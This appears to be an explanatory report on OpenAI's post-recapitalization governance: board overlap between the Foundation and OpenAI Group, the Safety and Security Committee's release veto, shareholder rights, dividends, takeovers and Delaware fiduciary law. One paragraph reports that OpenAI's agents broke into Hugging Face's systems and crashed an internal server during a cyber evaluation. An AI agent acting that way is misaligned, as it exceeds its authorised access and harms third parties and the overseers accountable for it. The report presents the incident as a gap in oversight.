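Most of the people who exercise the Foundation's power over OpenAI Group also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. All except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. In July, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. If there were no other changes, the Foundation then had ten directors and the company had nine.

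Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, cannot sit on the company's board. He attends its meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the same information as its directors. The agreement with California also required the Foundation to have a second director who sits only on its own board within a year of the recapitalization, by late October 2026. As of early September, OpenAI had not named one.

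OpenAI argues that the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards know the business well and can weigh the mission when they make commercial decisions, instead of hearing about those decisions afterwards. Two separate boards might also reach a standoff like the one in 2023.

But supervisors usually need some distance from the people they supervise, and nine of the Foundation's ten board members are also directors of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation's board considers replacing OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission, those nine are judging their own work. The agreement with California requires everyone who sits on both boards to be trained each year on how their duties differ between the two roles. This training, provided by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, can help directors recognise a conflict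 of interest but doesn't remove it.

The overlap also matters to public shareholders who have no particular interest in the mission. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over its board would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover bid from Elon Musk. The same control shares can protect both a charitable mission and the jobs of the people in charge, and an investor who thinks OpenAI Group is badly run would face the same obstacle whichever they were protecting.

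OpenAI Group's bylaws also make the chief executive harder to dismiss. Since October 2025, dismissing him has required the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, which relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him. On a board of nine with Altman as the only employee, six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him, so three could block his dismissal.

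The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing the directors who support the chief executive and letting the new board dismiss him. If the Foundation's board still acts by simple majority, six of its ten members could start that process. But they would first have to remove colleagues from the company's board, which is a more drastic step than the one the directors took in 2023.

### The power to stop a release

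The Foundation has its most direct power over the business through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing an AI model, or halt the release, even when the model meets the risk thresholds that would normally allow its release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

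The committee can stop a new model that may be worth billions of dollars in sales, and public shareholders have no vote on that decision or on who sits on the committee. In November 2025 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If shareholders removed D'Angelo from OpenAI Group's board, he could keep his committee seat, because the committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI Group's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions.

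Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its questions had delayed releases in many other cases. He said the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence of the committee's power than a clause in an agreement, but Not For Private Gain noted in September that the public still did not know when or why the committee had acted. A one-week delay would be much weaker evidence than one that let a competitor get ahead.

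The extent of the committee's approval right is also unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract, or the board resolution of September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority. Wiblin observed in his interview with Whitmer that if the committee can decide for itself what counts as safety and security, it could set almost any condition for a release. A narrow definition in the contract would make the committee much weaker.

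The definition matters because a power that covers only releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, before any release. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

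The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own. Under the agreement with California, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is needed if the two disagree. So if the committee does lack staff, it is probably because the Foundation has not insisted on them. That would not be very surprising, since nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board.

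### The votes one by one

The table shows who holds each of the usual shareholder votes under the October 2025 terms. "Voting shareholders" means holders of any ordinary shares that carry votes. OpenAI Group could sell shares to the public with full voting rights, reduced voting rights or none.

| Matter | Who decides | What the S-1 should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | The Foundation alone | Whether this survives the listing unchanged |
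| Removing directors | The Foundation at any time, or other shareholders by two-thirds, for up to a third of the board in twelve months | Which classes count towards the two-thirds |
| Charter amendments | The board proposes and voting shareholders approve. Some changes need the Foundation's consent, and Delaware law gives a class its own vote on changes that harm its rights | Whether the listed shares vote on ordinary amendments |
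| Mergers | The board proposes and voting shareholders usually approve. The Foundation must also consent to a sale of the company | Whether the listed shares vote |
| Auditors | A committee of the company's board | Whether shareholders get a vote to ratify the choice |
| Executive pay | A committee of the company's board | Whether the listed shares carry an advisory vote |
| Shareholder proposals | Voting shareholders, usually without binding the board | Who may submit one |

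The Foundation can elect OpenAI Group's board for as long as it holds its Class N stock, and nothing in the California memorandum ends that power when the company lists. The certificate could still change, with the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to the attorney general. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that after an IPO the Foundation would keep its powers and the committee would keep its approval right.

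Ordinary shareholders could have the most power over charter amendments and mergers, if their shares carry votes. The Foundation can block a merger alone, but in the example with 1,000 shares, it has only 234 ordinary votes and needs another 267 to pass one. If the listed shares had no votes, their holders would keep only the separate class vote that Delaware law provides on charter amendments that harm the rights of their class. That vote would not normally cover a merger, so a buyer could acquire the company without their approval.

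Delaware law does not require shareholders to vote on the auditor, and federal law makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for the appointment. Many listed companies ask shareholders to ratify the choice anyway. OpenAI promised California that OpenAI Group would have an audit and risk committee of only independent directors, and similar committees for pay and nominations. The company's own board decides which directors count as independent. In September there was still no public confirmation that the three committees existed.

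Executive pay is one of the few subjects on which federal rules require most listed companies to consult shareholders, through an advisory vote at least once every three years. The board can ignore the result, although a heavy defeat is embarrassing and often leads to changes. At OpenAI Group, shareholders could not vote out the directors who set the pay after such a defeat. Holders of non-voting shares would not normally take part even in the advisory vote.

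Shareholder proposals are similarly weak because most are only requests. Federal rules have long allowed investors to put proposals on the company's ballot if they have held enough voting shares for a required period. A shareholder might propose, for example, that OpenAI Group publish its contract with the Foundation on the Safety and Security Committee's approval right. The board could refuse even if every other shareholder voted in favour, and only the Foundation could then replace the whole board.

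## Who decides on dividends, a sale of the company and the sale of the foundation's shares?

OpenAI Group's board decides whether to pay a dividend, and the Foundation chooses that board. The board, the Foundation and usually the voting shareholders must agree to a sale of the whole company. The Foundation alone decides when to sell its own shares, although securities law may delay a sale. Public shareholders could normally sell theirs at any time.

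### Dividends

OpenAI has no published dividend policy. Its closest statement is a May 2025 assurance to California's attorney general that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits" (OpenAI, 2025). The assurance does not promise other shareholders anything.

A dividend soon after a listing is unlikely, because OpenAI Group loses money and needs cash for computing power. Delaware law might still allow one. Most of what investors pay for new shares counts towards surplus, so a loss-making company that has recently raised a lot of money can lawfully pay some of it out, though this would mostly return investors' own money to them.

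Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends for years, and their shareholders rely on a rising share price instead. Nonprofit control would matter more once OpenAI Group's growth slows and it has more cash than it can use well. Shareholders of an ordinary company can threaten to replace a board that keeps the cash, but OpenAI Group's shareholders could not. Its board could spend the money on safety research or free access for users and justify this by citing the company's mission.

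The Foundation would lose its part of any dividend that the board withheld. But dividends are an expensive way to fund its grants. The Foundation owns about 22% of the equity, so the company would have to pay about $4.5 billion to all shareholders for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. If the Foundation sold $1 billion of its shares instead, the company would keep its cash. A board that wanted to help both the Foundation and the business would probably prefer share sales.

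Delaware courts generally refuse to order a dividend unless a shareholder proves fraud or a gross abuse of discretion. In the best-known American case that shareholders won, the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company in 1919 to pay a dividend of about $19 million. Ford had a surplus of almost $112 million, and Henry Ford had said openly that he wanted to spread the benefits of the business more widely, but the court did not block his expansion plans. A PBC's directors are in a stronger position than Ford was, because the law requires them to weigh such aims.

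A shareholder would have a better case if the Foundation received money that other shareholders did not. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a minority shareholder complained that Sinclair, which owned about 97% of a company, had drained it through dividends. The Delaware Supreme Court did not require Sinclair to prove that the dividends were fair, since every share had received the same amount. But it did require Sinclair to prove that the company's dealings with another Sinclair business were fair. By the same reasoning, a shareholder could challenge a buyback in which OpenAI Group paid a generous price to the Foundation alone.

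OpenAI Group's duty to supply the Foundation with free staff and technology also benefits only one shareholder. But people who buy shares in a listing will be able to read about that duty before they buy, which makes it harder to challenge.

### How a sale of the company would proceed

A friendly takeover usually takes the form of a merger, in which the buyer pays the shareholders and their old shares cease to exist. At OpenAI Group it would involve these steps:

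1. The company's board negotiates the merger agreement and approves it.
2. The Foundation notifies the California attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control.
3. The Foundation's board consents in writing, before the company signs a binding agreement.
4. Holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote approve the merger.
5. Shareholders who reject the price can, in some cases, ask a court to value their shares.

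Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the sale at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so stopping the sale would probably require going to court.

Because the two boards overlap so much, mostly the same people would approve the deal twice, under different duties.

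Shareholders have less say over the sale of part of the business. The Foundation must consent to any sale of "material assets", but Delaware law gives shareholders a vote only on a sale of all or substantially all of the assets. OpenAI Group could therefore sell an important division with the Foundation's consent but without a shareholder vote.

The court valuation in the last step is called appraisal. To get it, a shareholder must demand it in writing before the vote, not vote for the merger, and keep the shares until the deal closes. The Court of Chancery then decides the shares' fair value, which the company pays in cash. Owners of listed shares generally have this right if the buyer pays cash, but not if it pays entirely in other listed shares. The court dismisses very small claims against listed companies, normally those where the shares make up no more than 1% of the class and are worth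 no more than $1 million.

Appraisal can leave a shareholder worse off than accepting the deal, because fair value excludes gains that the merger creates. Hewlett-Packard bought Aruba Networks for $24.67 a share in 2015. Some shareholders demanded appraisal, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court awarded them $19.10 a share.

### Why a hostile bid would fail

When a board refuses to sell the company, a hostile bidder offers to buy shares directly from their owners. It often also nominates its own board candidates, who would approve a merger. OpenAI Group's shareholders could sell to such a bidder, but they couldn't elect its candidates.

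Suppose a bidder offers 30% more than OpenAI Group's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, and every other shareholder except the Foundation accepts. The bidder spends almost $1.3 trillion on 78% of the ordinary shares and receives the same percentage of any dividend, but the Foundation still appoints the board. The bidder cannot choose the chief executive or merge OpenAI Group with its own business, so paying a premium would be foolish.

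A bidder would have to persuade the Foundation instead. In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and its board unanimously rejected the offer. The Foundation could also reject a much better offer to shareholders, as the trust that controls the American chocolate company Hershey has done.

Public shareholders lose the chance of a takeover premium, the amount by which a bid exceeds the market price. Premiums of 20% to 40% are common. A 2% chance each year of a bid at a 30% premium would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to the expected return on a share.

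At its present size, OpenAI Group is probably much less likely than that to receive a bid, since a 30% premium alone would cost $375 billion. A bid would become more realistic if the share price collapsed, which is also when shareholders would most want a buyer. The threat of a takeover can also push managers to run a company well, and OpenAI's managers would not face that threat.

Investors who know that a takeover bid is unlikely can decline to pay extra for the chance of one. If this lowers the IPO price, OpenAI's existing owners bear the cost. New shareholders lose only if they overestimated the chance of a takeover.

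Public shareholders could also miss out on a premium if the Foundation sold its control, because Delaware law generally allows a controlling holder to sell control at a higher price without sharing the difference. The California memorandum does not say whether the Foundation could sell its Class N stock to someone else. The S-1 should state whether it could, and whether a buyer of control would have to offer other shareholders the same price.

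### The Foundation's stake and its warrant

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI completed the recapitalization. By 31 December 2025, its equity was worth $140.2 billion, and it held rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report based on a tax filing the newspaper obtained. The total makes the Foundation the country's largest charity by estimated assets.

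OpenAI's description of its structure still lists the foundation's stake as 26%, the figure from October 2025, so any newer percentage is an estimate. The March funding round reduced the stake to around 22% if investors receive shares for all the "committed capital" that OpenAI (2026) announced. The roughly $11 billion raised in November barely changes that estimate. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake is worth about $275 billion.

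The true percentage may differ by a point or so. New shares for employees would reduce it. It would be higher if Amazon does not yet have the shares for $35 billion of its investment, which depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. In that case, a listing could dilute existing holders through both the sale of shares to the public and Amazon's remaining investment.

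OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain noted in September that OpenAI had not clarified whether its part would come from new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall from 22% to 17% and other investors' percentages would stay the same. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, all existing shareholders would be diluted.

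The Foundation's warrant is a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation receives them if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares it receives. The $26.8 billion of share rights in the tax filing is probably an estimate of the warrant's value at the end of 2025.

OpenAI does not say how many shares the warrant covers, but a common type works like this. Suppose the share price was $100 at the recapitalization and the warrant covers 100 shares at $1,000 each. If the price is $900 in 2040, the Foundation receives nothing. If it is $1,250, the Foundation gains $250 per share, or $25,000 in total, which it receives as 20 new shares. If it is $2,000, the gain is $100,000 and the Foundation receives 50 new shares.

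These new shares would dilute other shareholders, but only after those shareholders had made a very large gain. The warrant restores a little of the claim on extreme profits that the Foundation gave up along with the profit caps. Judging by the valuations in later funding rounds, the share price has roughly doubled since October 2025, so it would have to rise almost fivefold from its current level to reach the threshold.

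The warrant may also make the Foundation less keen on dividends. A dividend takes cash out of the company, which lowers the share price and makes the threshold harder to reach. Some warrants adjust the threshold to allow for this, but OpenAI does not mention such an adjustment.

### Why the Foundation may need to sell

The Foundation has promised far more money than it holds in cash. It has committed $25 billion to charitable work, without a time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It began 2025 with about $14 million and gave away roughly $41 million that year. Selling some of its shares is the most obvious way to raise $25 billion, though the Foundation could also borrow against them or receive donations from OpenAI Group.

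The Foundation could start selling shares before a listing, because private investors already buy OpenAI shares from employees. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and about $7 billion in a later sale at the $852 billion valuation, which CNBC confirmed, according to insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. Raising $25 billion would take more than three sales of that size. After a listing, the Foundation could sell smaller amounts whenever it needed money.

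The Foundation also has a reason to sell shares before it needs the cash, because almost all its wealth depends on OpenAI. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). If OpenAI's share price halved, the Foundation would lose about $137 billion, more than five times its giving commitment.

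If the Foundation had sold $25 billion of shares at the October 2025 price, though, it would have missed their rise in value to a little over $50 billion today.

The case for waiting is weaker if the money is most useful soon. Not For Private Gain criticises the slow pace of grants partly because Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Money to make society more resilient to AI may do less good if it arrives after the technology it is meant to prepare for.

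### What sales would do to control and the share price

The Foundation would still appoint OpenAI Group's board if it sold every ordinary share, because its control comes from the Class N stock. The California memorandum does not require it to keep a minimum financial stake. If it kept none, it would resemble Anthropic's trust, which appoints directors without having a financial stake in the company.

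The table starts from a 22% stake and a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It assumes that the price stays constant and that each ordinary share has one vote on removing directors.

| What the Foundation wants to fund | Shares it sells | Stake left | Directors it appoints | Share of other investors' votes needed to remove a director it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | None | 22% | All | 85% |
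| One year of grants at the pledged rate | $1 billion | 21.9% | All | 85% |
| A year of spending at 5% of the stake | $13.75 billion | 20.9% | All | 84% |
| The whole giving commitment | $25 billion | 20% | All | 83% |
| A fully diversified endowment | $275 billion | 0% | All | 67% |

Paying for the entire $25 billion commitment would therefore barely affect the Foundation's power.

A large sale would probably lower the share price. Suppose news of a $25 billion sale pushes it down by 10%. The Foundation's remaining shares, worth $250 billion before the fall, would lose $25 billion, as much as the sale was supposed to raise. Public shareholders' shares would also lose 10% of their value.

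Some of that fall would come from the extra supply of shares. Some would come from investors' suspicion that a sudden sale is a sign of bad news, since the Foundation's directors know OpenAI Group's confidential plans. Regular sales on a schedule announced in advance would alarm investors less, because they would follow the Foundation's grant budget. A fixed schedule also helps a seller show that it did not trade on inside information.

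Because the Foundation controls the company, federal securities rules would limit how quickly it could sell its shares. In ordinary sales on an exchange, it could usually sell no more than 1% of the listed class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is higher, in any three months. At the current valuation, 1% of all the ordinary shares is worth $12.5 billion. The Foundation could sell more at once through a separate registered offering, which would give the market warning.

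### Could tax law force a sale?

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, despite its name. Private foundations usually get their money from one family or company, and they face stricter rules under US tax law than public charities do. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 describes the nonprofit as "other than a private foundation". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization, which some commentators thought had changed its status.

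A private foundation must generally spend about 5% of its investment assets each year on grants and other charitable purposes. For a stake of $275 billion, this would be $13.75 billion a year. Without dividends, the Foundation would have to sell about 1.1% of OpenAI Group every year to raise the money. The $1 billion it pledged for its first year of larger grants is less than 0.4% of its present stake.

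A private foundation and its insiders, such as directors and major donors, can also normally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. The Foundation elects all of them, so its holding would count as far more than its 22% stake. Selling every ordinary share would therefore not be enough to meet the limit, and the Foundation would probably have to give up its control shares as well.

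The Foundation could argue that OpenAI Group's business directly serves its charitable purpose, since the law exempts some businesses that do. Nobody knows whether the Internal Revenue Service would accept this argument for a company worth over a trillion dollars. The Foundation therefore has a strong reason to remain a public charity, even though it could afford to spend 5% a year.

Large dividends might put that status at risk. Many public charities qualify by showing that enough of their support comes from the public over a five-year period. Dividends count towards a charity's total support and so reduce the percentage that comes from the public, but gains from selling investments aren't included in the total. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and $686,838 in investment income. If its status depends on such a test, it has another reason to prefer share sales to dividends.

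### The public shareholder's own right to sell

Someone who bought OpenAI Group's shares on an exchange could normally sell them the same day without anyone's permission. Earlier holders, such as founders, employees and private investors, may be bound by a lock-up, a contract in which they agree not to sell for a set period, typically 180 days according to SmartAsset. The contract is usually with the banks that run the listing, which can often waive it early.

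Lock-ups protect new shareholders from heavy selling in the first months of trading, but they only postpone it. When a lock-up ends, many holders can sell at once, and the price may fall. At OpenAI, some of the demand to sell has built up over years. Employees had to wait two years before they could sell, and in the October 2025 sale none could sell more than $30 million, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Around 75 people reached that limit. Sales before the listing should somewhat reduce the pressure to sell afterwards.

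OpenAI has not announced lock-up terms for its own listing. Banks would probably ask the Foundation to sign a lock-up agreement, since even a rumour that it was selling shares could unsettle the market.

Public shareholders themselves may face one restriction. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* mentions "compliance-oriented ownership restrictions" in the company's certificate but does not describe them. Delaware law lets a company limit who may own its shares or how many one person may hold, and some companies use such limits to comply with rules on foreign ownership. Such a limit could restrict who a shareholder can sell to, so the S-1 would need to explain any that applies to the listed shares.

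## What do directors owe shareholders when the mission costs money, and who can sue?

If the directors of OpenAI Group or Anthropic put the mission first and the share price fell as a result, shareholders who sued them would probably lose, because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors may give up profit for a public purpose. They would have a better chance if they could show that the company misled them or that the controlling body enriched itself at their expense.

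### The limits on a mission in an ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company already have wide freedom to forgo profit. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest, and rarely question their decisions. Directors who delay a product or keep a service free can usually explain how this might increase profit later.

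They are more exposed if they say openly that it won't. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned the rest. They charged for very few advertisements and saw the site as a public service. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States, the two men adopted three measures against it:

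1. a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares;
2. an offer of one new share for every five to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first right to buy its shares, which eBay refused;
3. a change to board elections that stopped eBay from electing a director on its own.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery cancelled the first two measures and upheld the third. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the dilution plan protected craigslist's culture, but the court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend such a plan with an aim that openly rejects increasing the company's value for its shareholders. The court did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. The case restricts what directors can do to a fellow shareholder in the name of a mission much more than it restricts how they run the business.

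### The duty to balance

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's board to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. It doesn't rank the three or set a minimum weight for any of them. In their critical study *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter point out that directors could lawfully give shareholders' returns a weight of only 20% and each of the other two interests 40%.

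The statute then protects directors who have struck this balance in three ways:

1. Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public purpose is meant to benefit. Someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue the board for neglecting the mission.
2. A decision satisfies the directors' duties to shareholders if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.
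3. If directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. Merely owning the company's shares does not create a conflict.

The third protection matters because a Delaware charter can include a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. OpenAI Group's charter has such a clause, according to Fried and Reiter. Shareholders who proved that its directors had badly balanced their interests against the mission could therefore ask a court to stop or reverse the decision, but the directors would normally pay no damages.

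A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, and facts based on those standards. A plaintiff might use the report to show that the board ignored its own standards.

### How many shares a plaintiff needs

As of August 2026, section 367 lets shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

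At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's offering, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. One wealthy investor, a small fund, or 241 people with 100 shares each could own that many. Without the $2 million alternative, they would need 2% of Anthropic, or roughly 360 million shares. OpenAI Group has not listed, so its shareholders need 2%, which is worth about $25 billion at the latest valuation. Listing there would open this kind of suit to many more shareholders.

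The threshold depends on the market value on the day the suit begins, so a plaintiff needs more shares after the price falls. At $58.10, which is 30% below $83, a plaintiff needs about 34,400 shares.

A suit over balancing will usually be derivative, which means shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The plaintiffs must have owned shares when the directors made the decision. They must also ask the board to bring the suit, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. That is hard to show when the directors would not have to pay damages.

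The ownership threshold applies only to suits over balancing. Someone with a single share can still sue if directors or a controlling holder enriched themselves at the company's expense.

### OpenAI Group's stricter rule

In the passage Fried and Reiter quote, OpenAI Group's charter requires the board to "solely consider the Mission", rather than balance interests, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any other interest on these issues. Directors who follow the rule satisfy their fiduciary duties, and neither directors nor officers are liable for following it or helping others to do so. Anthropic's charter has no equivalent, so its directors balance interests on every subject.

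The charter does not conflict with section 365 on its face, because it says OpenAI Group adopted the rule "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. The company thus decided in advance to favor safety. The memorandum with the California Attorney General instead bases the rule on section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. A shareholder could still argue that no charter can remove a duty that the statute imposes on every PBC.

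The scope of "safety and security issues" is also unclear. According to the California memorandum, it covers everything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do in that role. Halting the release of a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a military contract or the choice between using scarce computing power for safety research and for paying customers. Not For Private Gain regretted in November 2025 that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission. By September 2026, OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it read the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

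Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, since many AI projects raise safety or security questions. A broad reading would often allow directors to ignore profit, and sometimes require them to. The definition of safety and security may matter more to public shareholders than any of their votes.

The rule also does not always require caution. Directors might conclude that a quick release serves the mission better, for example by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful competitor. They might also consider revenue, because a company without money cannot pursue its mission. The rule bars them from considering shareholders' returns for their own sake, but a court would struggle to tell which reason motivated them.

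### A six-month delay under both rules

Suppose a listed AI company has finished a model that would bring in a lot of money. Internal tests suggest the model could help attackers break into computer networks, so the board delays its release for six months. The shares fall 30%, from $83 to $58.10, and a group of shareholders sues.

If the company balances shareholders' financial interests against its mission on every subject, as Anthropic does, the group needs about 34,400 shares to sue. It must then show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a choice that no sensible person would approve. If the board read the test results, heard opposing advice and recorded its reasons, the suit will almost certainly fail even though the share price fell, because an expensive delay isn't necessarily irrational.

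The group would have a better case if the board had decided in ten minutes without seeing any tests, or if the director who argued for the delay owned a large stake in a competitor. Even then, the six-month delay might be over before the court ruled.

OpenAI Group's directors could not weigh the shareholders' loss against the risk, even though a 30% fall from the company's latest valuation would cost its owners $375 billion. Directors who could weigh the two might reject the delay if it reduced the risk only slightly, but OpenAI Group's shareholders could not rely on that argument. They would have to argue that the decision was not really about safety. They might, for example, find emails showing that executives cited safety to hide a technical failure.

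The Foundation's committee could also order the delay. Shareholders might then sue the Foundation as the controlling holder. But Fried and Reiter think the committee is unlikely to breach any duty to the company by doing so, because the company's charter puts the mission first on these issues.

The two rules differ more if the board releases the model despite the warnings, to avoid a fall in the share price. A board under the balancing duty may be allowed to do this. At OpenAI Group it would break the charter, but shareholders would have little financial reason to complain. A few who care about the mission might sue. It is unclear whether they would need to hold $2 million of shares, because section 367 covers suits to enforce the balancing duty and their suit would enforce the charter rule. The Foundation could dismiss the directors, and the attorneys general could act if the Foundation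 failed in its own duties.

An ordinary company's board would probably win a suit over the delay too, since it could argue that a dangerous release would hurt the business in the long run. Shareholders are worse off at OpenAI Group and Anthropic mainly because they cannot vote out the board majority afterwards.

### What a controlling holder owes the others

A controlling shareholder must not use its power to take value from the company or the other shareholders. Delaware courts have traditionally applied the "entire fairness" test to deals between a company and its controller. The controller must prove that both the process and the price were fair. This is the strictest test in Delaware corporate law, and defendants try hard to avoid it.

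Suppose OpenAI Group, after listing, pays the Foundation $12 billion for shares with a market value of $10 billion. The other shareholders own about 78% of the company, so they bear around $1.6 billion of the $2 billion overpayment. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held in a case about Match Group that a controller could avoid the fairness test for such a deal only if it was approved by both independent directors and a majority of the shares held by the other shareholders. The deal had to be made conditional on both approvals before serious negotiations began.

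Delaware relaxed this rule in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which it passed after several large companies had moved to other states or threatened to. Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger (2025), in *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, explain that either approval is now enough for most deals with a controller:

1. A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to negotiate and reject the deal, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
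2. The deal depends on a vote of the disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes cast are in favour.

If the deal has neither approval, the defendants can still win by proving that it was fair. A controller that wants to take the company off the stock exchange must get both approvals or prove fairness. If a deal has the approval it needs, a court cannot award damages or undo the deal for a breach of fiduciary duty.

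OpenAI Group could therefore make its $12 billion purchase without asking public shareholders, as long as it could find two suitable directors. Finding them might be hard, because in July 2026 all nine of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board. A plaintiff could argue that people who owe loyalty to the Foundation cannot judge a deal with it.

But Senate Bill 21 also makes that argument harder to win at a listed company. If the board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence standards, including independence from the controller, courts presume that the director is disinterested. A plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption, and it is not enough by itself that the controller chose the director. The Foundation could avoid the dispute by appointing at least two company directors who don't sit on its own board.

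The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Senate Bill 21 on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court rejected arguments that the law unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery and that it could not end claims that had already arisen. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections for Controlling Stockholder* describes the law as effectively undoing years of court decisions that protected minority shareholders. The law's supporters say the old procedures were so complicated that companies failed them over technicalities.

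A controller can also harm others by voting. In a 2024 opinion that Noreuil and colleagues summarise, the Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to change a company's situation must not harm the company or the other shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. The controller must show that it acted in good faith for a legitimate aim and chose reasonable means. This could apply if the Foundation replaced OpenAI Group's board to cancel a product. But Senate Bill 21 has since barred shareholders from recovering damages for carelessness alone.

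### Can a nonprofit or a trust be a controller?

The statutory definition of a controlling stockholder depends on votes for directors, so a nonprofit can meet it. Fried and Reiter read OpenAI Group's charter as giving the Foundation a majority of those votes as long as it owns even one Class N share. On that reading, the Foundation would remain a controller even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

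Anthropic's trust also appears to qualify as a controller because its Class T stock elects a majority of the board, although the trust has no economic stake. The co-founders may be controllers too, if their 50.1% of the vote extends to electing directors generally.

But controller status has few consequences for a holder that receives nothing, because the stricter rules apply when the controller is on the other side of a deal or gets a benefit that other shareholders do not share. The Foundation could easily be in that position, since it owns shares and a warrant and receives free services from OpenAI Group. The trust has much less to gain from Anthropic.

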